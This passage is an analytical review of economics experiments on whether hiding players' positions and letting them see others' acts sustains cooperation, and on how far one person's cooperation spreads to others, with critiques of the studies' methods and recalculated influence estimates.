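When players saw only one act, the theory allows them to contribute sometimes after seeing a defection. For four players and r = 3, it requires them to do so 53% of the time, and they did so 54% of the time. Players who saw a contribution contributed 80% of the time, so the direct influence of a contribution on the next player was about 0.26. If later players all responded alike, a first player's contribution led to roughly 0.35 further contributions. Including her own, she got back 1.01 for every 1 she paid in, which is just breaking even. A player who knew only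 that she was not first got back about 0.90 on average.

Most players therefore needed a little concern for others. A contributor with no influence lost £1.25 while others gained £11.25, so she would break even if she gave their welfare a weight of 0.11.

### What the classification can distinguish

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated the share of subjects who followed each of four rules. They assumed that each subject kept to one rule for all ten rounds but sometimes made a mistake, and they found the shares and error rate that made the observed choices most likely. Subjects' choices matched their estimated rules 82–89% of the time.

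| Type | When she contributes after seeing two acts | Two acts, hidden | One act, hidden | Two acts, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory type | Only if both contributed | 18% | 26% | 26%, including any free riders |
| Conditional cooperator | If at least one contributed | 44% | 24% | 67% |
| Altruist | Always | 32% | 41% | 7% |
| Free rider | Never | 6% | 9% | Counted with the theory type |

When players see two acts, the theory type and the conditional cooperator differ only in how they respond to one contribution and one defection. The theory type defects because she believes she cannot prevent further defection. But the method would also count someone as a theory type if she doesn't care about influence and only contributes when everyone she has seen contributes. Similarly, it would count someone as a conditional cooperator if she contributes after a mixed sample because she hopes to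 encourage the next player. So the method can identify the rule a player follows, but not her motive for following it.

The close match between 53% and 54% is less impressive given these shares. Altruists, who contribute regardless of what they see, made up 41% of the subjects who saw one act, so they added 41 points to the contribution rate after a defection. Theory types made up 26%, and if they contributed 53% of the time after a defection, they added 14 points. The sum of 55% is almost exactly the observed total, but three quarters of it comes from altruists, who were not following the theory.

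When players know their positions, the theory type and the free rider both always defect, so we can't distinguish them by their choices. The 26% in the last column is not evidence that a quarter of people reason as Gallice and Monzón suppose.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that some of the altruists were really trying to encourage later players. They note that the share of altruists fell to 7% when positions were known and subjects could expect the last player to defect. This is one of the better signs of an influence motive in the data. However, each treatment used different people, and the estimates are imprecise. For players who saw two acts with hidden positions, the 95% interval is 13% to 51% for altruists and 2% to 34% for theory types.

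Anwar and Georgalos tested their method on simulated players whose types they knew, and it estimated the share of each type well at error rates like those in the experiment. But every simulated player followed one of the four rules, so the test could not show whether those four include the rules that real people use.

### A prisoner's dilemma in groups of five

*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, reports a later experiment, also at Lancaster. The 85 participants played in groups of five that changed every round. Each player made one choice, which applied to a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. Players who moved third or later saw the previous two players' choices but did not learn their own positions.

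The payoffs in tokens were as follows (Row's first):

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 500, 500 | 50, 600 |
| Row defects | 600, 50 | 100, 100 |

Mutual cooperation is worth 400 more than mutual defection, and exploiting a cooperator brings a further 100, so g, the ratio of the second amount to the first, is 0.25. With five players who each see two acts, the trigger rule is an equilibrium if g is at most 0.33. Someone who has seen two cooperators expects 2,000 tokens from cooperating and 1,900 from defecting. At 250 tokens to the pound, she earns 40p more by cooperating, if she is sure the others follow the rule.

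The results below come from the first ten rounds, in which subjects stated a choice for every sample they might see.

| What the player had seen | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first place) | 53% |
| One defection (second place) | 44% |
| One cooperator (second place) | 44% |
| Two defections | 41% |
| One cooperator and one defection | 37% |
| Two cooperators | 38% |

On average, subjects did not respond to what they saw. Direct influence was therefore about zero, and anyone who cooperated to encourage later players was mistaken about how they would respond. The higher cooperation rate among subjects in first place could still mean that some of them tried to encourage others.

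This experiment classifies 48% of subjects as free riders and 28% as theory types. These shares are hard to reconcile with the table. If more than a quarter of subjects cooperated after seeing two cooperators and defected after seeing a defection, the overall cooperation rate should have risen with the amount of cooperation subjects saw, unless others did the opposite, which none of the four types does.

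The payoffs may explain this. If a player takes the others' choices as given, defecting gains her 100 tokens against each cooperator but only 50 against each defector. Seeing cooperators therefore makes defection more tempting, which may cancel out the wish to return their cooperation. The larger gain against cooperators also means that Heller and Mohlin's condition for cooperation between strangers, that g be less than l, fails here. In the public goods game, by contrast, a contribution costs £1.25 whatever the others do.

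The experiment cannot show whether hiding positions helped, because it had no treatment in which later players knew their positions. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* likens its results to those of *Cooperation in a sequential dilemma game* (Vyrastekova and Funaki, 2018), which tested Nishihara's version of the theory. That study found widespread free-riding and no difference between giving players no information and full information about the order and earlier acts. The theory predicts free-riding in both cases, so the lack of a difference does not count against it.

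### Groups of eight

A separate team, Riyanto, Roy and Wong, ran the largest of these experiments with 288 students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (*Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, 2025). The students played a public goods game in groups of eight for 40 rounds and took each position five times. As in the first Lancaster experiment, they stated a choice for every sample they might see. The team varied r and the number of earlier acts that players saw.

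| Earlier acts seen | Positions | r | Lowest r for full contribution | Contributors out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hidden | 5 | 8 (no longer a dilemma) | Significantly fewer than 5 |
| 2 | Hidden | 5 | 2.29 | About 5 |
| 5 | Hidden | 5 | 4 | About 5 |
| All (up to 7) | Known | 5 | 8 (no longer a dilemma) | About 5 |
| 2 | Hidden | 3 | 2.29 | About 3 |
| 5 | Hidden | 3 | 4 | About 3 |

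At r = 5, players contributed more when they could see what earlier players had done, but hiding their positions from them made no further difference. This differs from what Anwar and Georgalos found. Riyanto and colleagues suggest that the larger groups explain this, since contributions fell only gradually over the last four positions. Alternatively, the 8-point difference at Lancaster may have been partly due to chance.

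This experiment is also the best test of the prediction that people cooperate more when they see fewer predecessors. At r = 3, everyone can contribute in equilibrium if players see two earlier acts, but nobody will if they see five. In the experiment, about three in eight players contributed in both treatments, rising to about 60% in both when every act they saw was a contribution.

Players who had seen no defection contributed at the same rate whether they saw one act or two. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that contributions are highest when players see just one act, based on averages of 72% with one act and 68% with two. But they gave equal weight to every kind of sample, so samples without a defection made up half of the first average and only a third of the second. At r = 3, the theory allows full contribution in both treatments, so this comparison could not have tested the threshold.

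In Singapore, more players contributed when the sample they saw contained more contributions, and most still contributed when only a small share of the sample was defections. This is closer to the copying rule than to the trigger rule. It also explains why the number of acts they saw mattered so little, because under the copying rule a player who sees more acts responds less to each person's act, so the total response stays the same.

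Players do not seem to have contributed mainly to influence others. At r = 5, about 80% contributed after seeing a sample in which everyone had contributed, whether or not they knew their positions and however late they moved. The last player, who knew that nobody would follow, was about as willing to contribute as the others.

Riyanto and colleagues find that, among players who have seen the same number of contributions, later players contribute less. They attribute this to early players' hope of influencing others. But when players see the whole history, the later players have also seen more defections. If the fourth and eighth players have each seen three contributions, the eighth has also seen four defections, while the fourth has seen none. A conditional cooperator would therefore contribute less in eighth place even if she never thought about influence.

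The effect of r also has more than one explanation. Cutting r from 5 to 3 raises the net cost of a contribution from 0.375 to 0.625 and lowers the others' total gain from 4.375 to 2.625. Without any influence, the weight a person would need to give others' welfare to justify contributing rises from 0.09 to 0.24. People who care somewhat about others would therefore contribute less at r = 3, whatever they thought about their successors.

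Hiding positions may help keep contributions from falling over time. When players in Singapore could see no earlier acts, contributions fell steeply for about 15 rounds. They also fell at first when positions were known, but hardly changed when positions were hidden. Anwar and Georgalos also found that contributions fell by about 2 percentage points a round when positions were known, but did not fall significantly when positions were hidden. People may gradually learn that late players free-ride more, which they can't learn without knowing who is late.

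Groups in Singapore stayed together for all 40 rounds, so the last player in a round might have contributed to keep the others cooperating in later rounds. Riyanto and colleagues think this unlikely, since nobody could track individuals and only eight randomly chosen rounds counted for payment. But random payment does not weaken the motive much, because it lowers the expected value of every round equally, and later rounds matter just as much relative to the present one. The last players at Lancaster are better evidence on this point because they joined new groups each round.

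### What the designs leave untested

None of the three experiments measured what subjects expected later players to do. Someone who contributes to influence later players must think that her contribution will change what they do, so asking about this belief could distinguish her from a conditional cooperator who behaves identically. Anwar and Georgalos recommend measuring beliefs in future work.

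A more direct test would show two players the same sample and tell only one of them that the next player will see her choice. Any difference between their choices would come from having an observer. Comparing the third and fourth players at Lancaster comes close to this test, but there were only 80 choices in each position.

Subjects also had little reason to expect others to follow the trigger rule. Universal defection is always an equilibrium, so low contributions can't refute the theory. But the theory cannot explain why self-interested people would contribute where defection is the only equilibrium, as many subjects did in last place and at r = 3 with samples of five. To test whether people respond to influence they are sure they have, experimenters could use computer players that follow the trigger rule, as Duffy and Xie did for contagious defection. They would also need larger rewards,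 because in the Lancaster public goods game, a player unsure whether she was third or last would have gained only 63p by contributing, even if everyone else had followed the rule.

Finally, all three experiments used students in groups of no more than eight, and in the groups of four and eight, subjects stated their choices in advance. Riyanto and colleagues used this method because people who wait their turn can guess their position from how long they have waited. Donors to a real appeal can make the same guess, but no subject in these experiments played a public goods game with that clue available and their position otherwise hidden.

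## Experiments on whether cooperation spreads from person to person

In the first Lancaster experiment, players who saw a contribution were about 26 percentage points more likely to contribute than players who saw a defection. This influence spreads beyond the first observers only if they in turn influence other people. Several teams have tried to measure how far one person's generosity spreads and have reached different conclusions.

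### How one token became four

In *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2009) reanalysed a public goods experiment that Fehr and Gächter had published in 2002. Its 240 subjects played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, as in the Zurich experiment described earlier. All four chose at the same time, then saw what the others had given. The groups changed for each of the six rounds so that no two people met twice. The subjects also played a version in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings.

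Players were matched at random, so generous people could not seek each other out. Suppose Ann played with Ben in the first round, and Ben played with Carla in the second. In the version without punishment, for each extra token Ann gave in round one, Ben gave 0.19 tokens more in round two and Carla gave 0.07 more in round three, although Carla had never met Ann.

Ann had three partners in the first round, and those three had nine new partners in total in the second. Fowler and Christakis added up all the statistically significant effects.

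| Who gave more | Extra tokens from each, per extra token from Ann | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's three partners | 0.19, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.17 in the next four rounds | 1.8 |
| Their nine new partners | 0.07 in round three and 0.07 in round five | 1.2 |

Others therefore gave three tokens for Ann's one, which is why Fowler and Christakis say that the group tripled each extra contribution. More than half of those three tokens came from people who had seen her contribution themselves. In the next round alone, her direct influence was 3 × 0.19, or 0.57. If influence passed only from each round to the next, her total influence would be 1.33, even in an endless chain. The reported total of three is higher mainly because Ann's partners kept giving more for several rounds.

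The figure of three probably overstates how many tokens reached the pool. Many subjects gave either 0 or 20, and the statistical method estimates what they would have given without those limits. If Ann's example moves someone's preferred contribution from −5 tokens to −4, the method counts an extra token, but the pool still gets nothing. Adding up only the significant effects could also bias the total in either direction, because it leaves out some real effects that were hard to detect and favours estimates that came out high by chance.

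The experimenters didn't assign Ann's contribution, either, so if everyone in a session became more or less generous together, it would look like influence. But Ben's response to Ann remained when Fowler and Christakis controlled for fixed differences between people and between sessions.

Influence was about equally strong when subjects could punish one another. Each partner's response was 0.18 with punishment and 0.19 without it, and the total was again three. But the often-quoted third degree of separation appeared only with punishment. Without punishment, the estimated effect at that distance was 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

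### A chain with only one path

Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015) ran a simpler test with 125 students at Stony Brook University, reported in *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*. Each student played a two-person public goods game twice, with a different partner each time. Each player had 10 tokens, and the program multiplied the pair's contributions by 1.5 and split the result equally.

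A computer posing as a student started each chain. It gave 9 tokens in half of the chains and 1 token in the others. The student paired with the computer then played with a second student, who saw only what the first student gave and then played once more.

The first student in each chain gave about 1.9 tokens more in their next game if the computer had given 9 tokens instead of 1, or 0.24 for each of the eight extra tokens. The second student gave only 0.29 tokens more in the generous chains than in the selfish ones, or 0.04 for each extra token, and this difference was not significant.

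Liu and colleagues conclude that there was direct but no indirect influence. However, their experiment could not have detected indirect influence of the size that their direct result implies. If each student passes on 0.24 of what she sees, the second student should respond by only 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06, which would produce a difference of about half a token. With 31 students in each condition and widely varying contributions, a difference would have had to be about 1.5 tokens to be distinguishable from chance.

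Students who had met the generous computer expected their next partner to give 5.2 tokens, while those who had met the selfish one expected 2.5. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, these expectations accounted for about a third of the influence. The students apparently treated one stranger's behaviour as evidence about other strangers, as conditional cooperators might.

### Fixed neighbours

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They arranged 24 players in a network, each with the same five neighbours for ten rounds. Players could contribute up to 10 points per round, and each point contributed paid 0.4 points to the contributor and to each neighbour. Contributions were about the same in all the networks tested, which ranged from four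 separate groups of six to a random network.

In further experiments, computers took four of the places and always gave either everything or nothing. Human players gave more when playing with generous computers and less when playing with selfish ones. In the separate groups of six, each extra point from a generous computer led its neighbours to give 1.04 extra points in total, or about 0.2 each. Across the five networks, this total ranged from 0.80 to 1.38.

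Suri and Watts then placed the generous computers in pairs, so that some players had two as neighbours and others had none but were two steps away. Players next to two computers gave more than players next to none, but less than players next to just one. Suri and Watts think so much generosity tempted people to free-ride. Players two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given when all the players were human.

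### Why the results seem to disagree

The results of the three experiments agree closely on how strongly one person responds to another, but they differ on the next step, where the effect should be small anyway.

| Experiment | Response to one extra unit | Expected at the second step | Measured at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and Christakis, without punishment | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.07 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.10) |
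| Liu and colleagues, simple averages | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.04, not significant |
| Liu and colleagues, allowing for individual differences | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.13, not significant |
| Suri and Watts, groups of six | About 0.2 | 0.04 per connecting path | No increase |

The expected figures are the response multiplied by itself. All the measured values except those of Suri and Watts are close to the expected ones. Fowler and Christakis could detect a small effect because they analysed over 8,000 pairings of a subject with a partner's earlier partner, though many of these pairings involved the same people.

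Suri and Watts argue that distance in the network partly measures the passage of time in the reshuffled groups, so the findings may instead reflect people's tendency to keep doing what they did before. That tendency could plausibly explain the later-round effects on Ann's own partners, but it does not explain Carla's response, since Carla never played with Ann.

Players with fixed neighbours also have more to respond to. A player two steps from a computer sees five people every round, and most of them are responding to others as well. If some players take advantage of a generous neighbour, they can cancel out the generosity of those who follow that neighbour's example.

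Fowler and Christakis later worked with Jordan, Rand and colleagues on another experiment, reported in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013). According to Tsvetkova and Macy, it found that generosity was contagious but did not spread beyond direct interaction. The evidence for direct influence is therefore solid, but the evidence that cooperation spreads further depends heavily on one reanalysis.

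### When people copy only bad examples

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, students gave 1.58 tokens less after playing with a selfish computer partner and 0.56 more after playing with a generous one. The experiment had no neutral partner for comparison, so the larger drop doesn't establish that selfishness spreads more easily than generosity. Contributions often fall when people repeat such games. If they would have fallen by half a token anyway, the two partners had about equal effects.

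Other results are mixed. Fowler and Christakis found no difference in how high and low contributions spread. In *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms*, Zhou, Liu and Ho (2015) had participants play a trust game with several groups in turn. It took three encounters with cooperative groups to offset one with a selfish group.

A better test needs to show what people do when they don't observe anyone else's choices. *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study on copying violations described above, included this comparison. In each of 20 rounds, 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania started with $10, as did a charity of their choice. They could give the charity up to $10, take up to $10 from it, or do neither. Separate surveys confirmed that people thought it was appropriate to give and inappropriate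 to take.

After the first round, the researchers put the students in groups of two or four. In some groups, members saw none of one another's choices, while in others they saw every choice. In a third set of groups, they also saw who had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series, which the researchers used as a slight sign that students had something in common.

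| What participants saw | Response per $1 that peers took | Response per $1 that peers gave | Change in average donation after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | −$0.49 |
| Peers' choices | −$0.24 | None | −$2.19 |
| Peers' choices and quiz answers | −$0.12 | +$0.20 | −$0.75 |

Donations fell barely more in groups that saw the quiz answers than in groups that saw nothing. Participants could not punish each other, and no participant's choice affected another's earnings or another's charity.

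The table shows how strongly people responded to their peers' average. Under the copying rule, this response equals direct influence, whatever the group's size. Among strangers, the response was 0.24 for taking and about zero for giving. Groups of two and four behaved alike, as the rule predicts.

People who were generous at first changed the most. Among strangers who could see one another's choices, the average gift of those who gave to the charity in the first round fell from $5.88 to $0.76. Those who neither gave nor took in the first round took an average of $3.08 in later rounds. They changed less than the givers, but there were more than twice as many of them, so they account for over half of the total decline. Those who took from the charity at first hardly changed. In a separate experiment, seeing how people actually behaved lowered participants' estimates of what others considered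 appropriate, but not their own view of what was right.

The quiz answers preserved a norm that few people were following. In every condition, the average participant took about $2 from the charity in the first round, and fewer than a fifth gave anything. Matching answers were also an odd sign of closeness. Only about a quarter of participants knew the answer, so most groups whose members answered alike shared only the fact that they didn't know it. The effect of such a weak cue suggests that stronger ties might have a larger effect, though Bicchieri and colleagues did not test this.

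### Receiving help and seeing it

In a public goods game, an observer also profits from the contribution she sees. She might then contribute out of gratitude, which would not motivate an observer who gained nothing. Tsvetkova and Macy designed their experiment to distinguish gratitude from the influence of observation alone.

Experimenters recruited groups of 150 people online. A person could earn money only if she was invited to do a short task, which paid $1 or $2 plus a $1 bonus. She could then give up the bonus so that a randomly chosen stranger from the group would also be invited. Some participants were invited by the experimenters, and others learned that they were invited because a stranger had given up a bonus. Some also saw how many bonuses other members had given up so far.

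Among people who could not see others' choices, receiving a stranger's gift multiplied the odds of giving up the bonus by seven. But only 47 of the 327 people who took part more than once ever varied their choice. Receiving a second gift had no further effect.

Among people who had received nothing from a stranger, those who saw up to 75 gifts were more likely to give than those who saw none, but those who saw more than 75 were not. Participants gave up the bonus 68% of the time overall, which limited how much seeing gifts could increase giving. The drop at high numbers is uncertain, because it was significant only when Tsvetkova and Macy analysed these participants together with those who had received a gift.

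Their paper opens with a 2012 case in which a customer at a Canadian drive-through paid for the next customer's order, and another 226 did the same. Other reported chains involved between 4 and 24 cars. Such stories are weak evidence of average influence, because nobody reports the times when the second driver accepts the free order and doesn't pay for the next one. Passing the favour on is also cheap for someone whose own order was free.

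Good examples seem to increase helping across a broader range of situations. *Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) combined 88 studies with 25,354 participants and found a moderate effect. The effect is greatest when people see how others benefit, according to UT Austin's *Cooperation Can Be Contagious Particularly When People See the Benefit for Others*. A combined estimate can't measure the total influence of an act, which also depends on how many people see it and whether they influence others in turn.

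### People who always contribute

A person who contributes every time may have more influence than someone whose partners see a single act. Weber and Murnighan, in *Suckers or Saviors?*, tested this by secretly placing an assistant in some groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players chose whether to contribute 60 units. Each contribution gave all four members 40 units, so the contributor lost 20 overall. The assistant contributed in every round.

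In the first of these experiments, the assistant's companions contributed in an average of 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 for members of ordinary groups. The assistant made about nine more contributions than a typical ordinary member, and her three companions together made seven to eight more than three such members would. This gives a total influence of about 0.85.

However, Weber and Murnighan left out one ordinary group because one member had chosen to contribute in the first 18 rounds. His companions had contributed almost every time. Chance decided which groups received an assistant, so a fair comparison should include this one. Including it raises the ordinary average to 8.3 rounds and lowers the assistant's total influence to 0.46.

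The next experiment had the same problem on a larger scale. Five of the nine ordinary groups contained at least one person who always contributed, and Weber and Murnighan compared the assistant's groups with only the other four. The estimate of total influence falls from about 1.8 to about 0.95 when all nine ordinary groups are included.

An assistant whom the others believed to be a doctoral student had more influence than one they believed to be a part-time secretary. None of the secretary's companions named her as the person who had influenced them most, but they still contributed more than members of the four groups in which nobody always contributed.

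Because these groups stayed together and everyone could see each numbered player's record, the companions may have been returning the assistant's favours directly. That would not happen between people who see each other only once.

Harrell (2019), in *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, compared leaders with ordinary members in 55 groups of four. In some groups, one randomly chosen leader could punish the others. In the rest, all members could punish each other. For each extra unit that a leader gave, each follower gave 0.23 more in the next round. The figure was 0.16 for a randomly chosen member of the groups without leaders.

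Followers might have copied leaders to avoid punishment, so Harrell ended the experiment with a single anonymous round in which nobody could punish. Followers still gave almost half a unit more for each extra unit their leader had given in the previous round. Ordinary members' giving had no clear effect of this kind. The leaders' influence seems to have lasted without punishment, though Harrell's analysis suggests that followers were mostly continuing habits they had formed while the leader could punish them.

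### Is this enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile?

A self-interested player needed a direct influence of 0.97 in the hundred-player game and 0.75 in the ten-player game. All the influences measured in the experiments without punishment are well below both figures. The highest for a single round is Fowler and Christakis's 0.57, and several others are about 0.25.

Small groups that stay together are more promising, because each later contribution returns more to the person who inspired it. The table compares the total influence a self-interested contributor would need with the influence she apparently had. It also gives the weight she would need to place on others' welfare, calculated from the payoffs in each experiment.

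| Experiment | Total influence needed | Total influence measured | Weight needed without influence | Weight needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and Christakis | No amount is enough | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | No amount is enough | 0.32, in an endless chain | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Suri and Watts, groups of six | 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Weber and Murnighan, first assistant experiment | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
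| Weber and Murnighan, second assistant experiment | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the people she influences pass the benefits on to new partners, so she has no selfish reason to contribute. In the bottom three, her influence returns most or all of what she gives up, and even slight concern for others makes up any shortfall. But these values are for steady contributions over many rounds, and a single contribution might achieve much less.

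In the other worked case, an act costs the contributor 1 and gives others 3, and she gives others' welfare a weight of 0.2. She needs a direct influence of at least 0.5 for the act to be worthwhile to her, and Fowler and Christakis's estimate reaches that level. If her direct influence were only 0.25, she would need a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.33 if nobody saw her.

### Whether contributors want to be followed

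This evidence shows how observers respond, but not that anyone cooperates in order to influence them. Computers and paid assistants set many of the examples. Fowler and Christakis's subjects made their own choices, but many contributed even though they never met the same partners again and so had no selfish reason to set an example.

Weber and Murnighan also looked for people who always contributed in two earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, about a third of subjects contributed in every round when each unit contributed returned 0.75 to every member of a group of four, but only 9% did so when it returned 0.30. Someone who contributes to influence others should behave this way, because their contributions are worth more to her at the higher return. But as in the Singapore experiment, kindness alone would produce the same pattern.

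The clearest evidence of motive comes from the student whose group Weber and Murnighan left out. He was studying mathematical methods in the social sciences, and the experimenter pointed out that, according to his field, he should not have contributed. He replied that his professors never talked about how people's choices affect one another, and that he had been curious. He contributed for 18 rounds and stopped for the last two, when he had little chance left to influence others.
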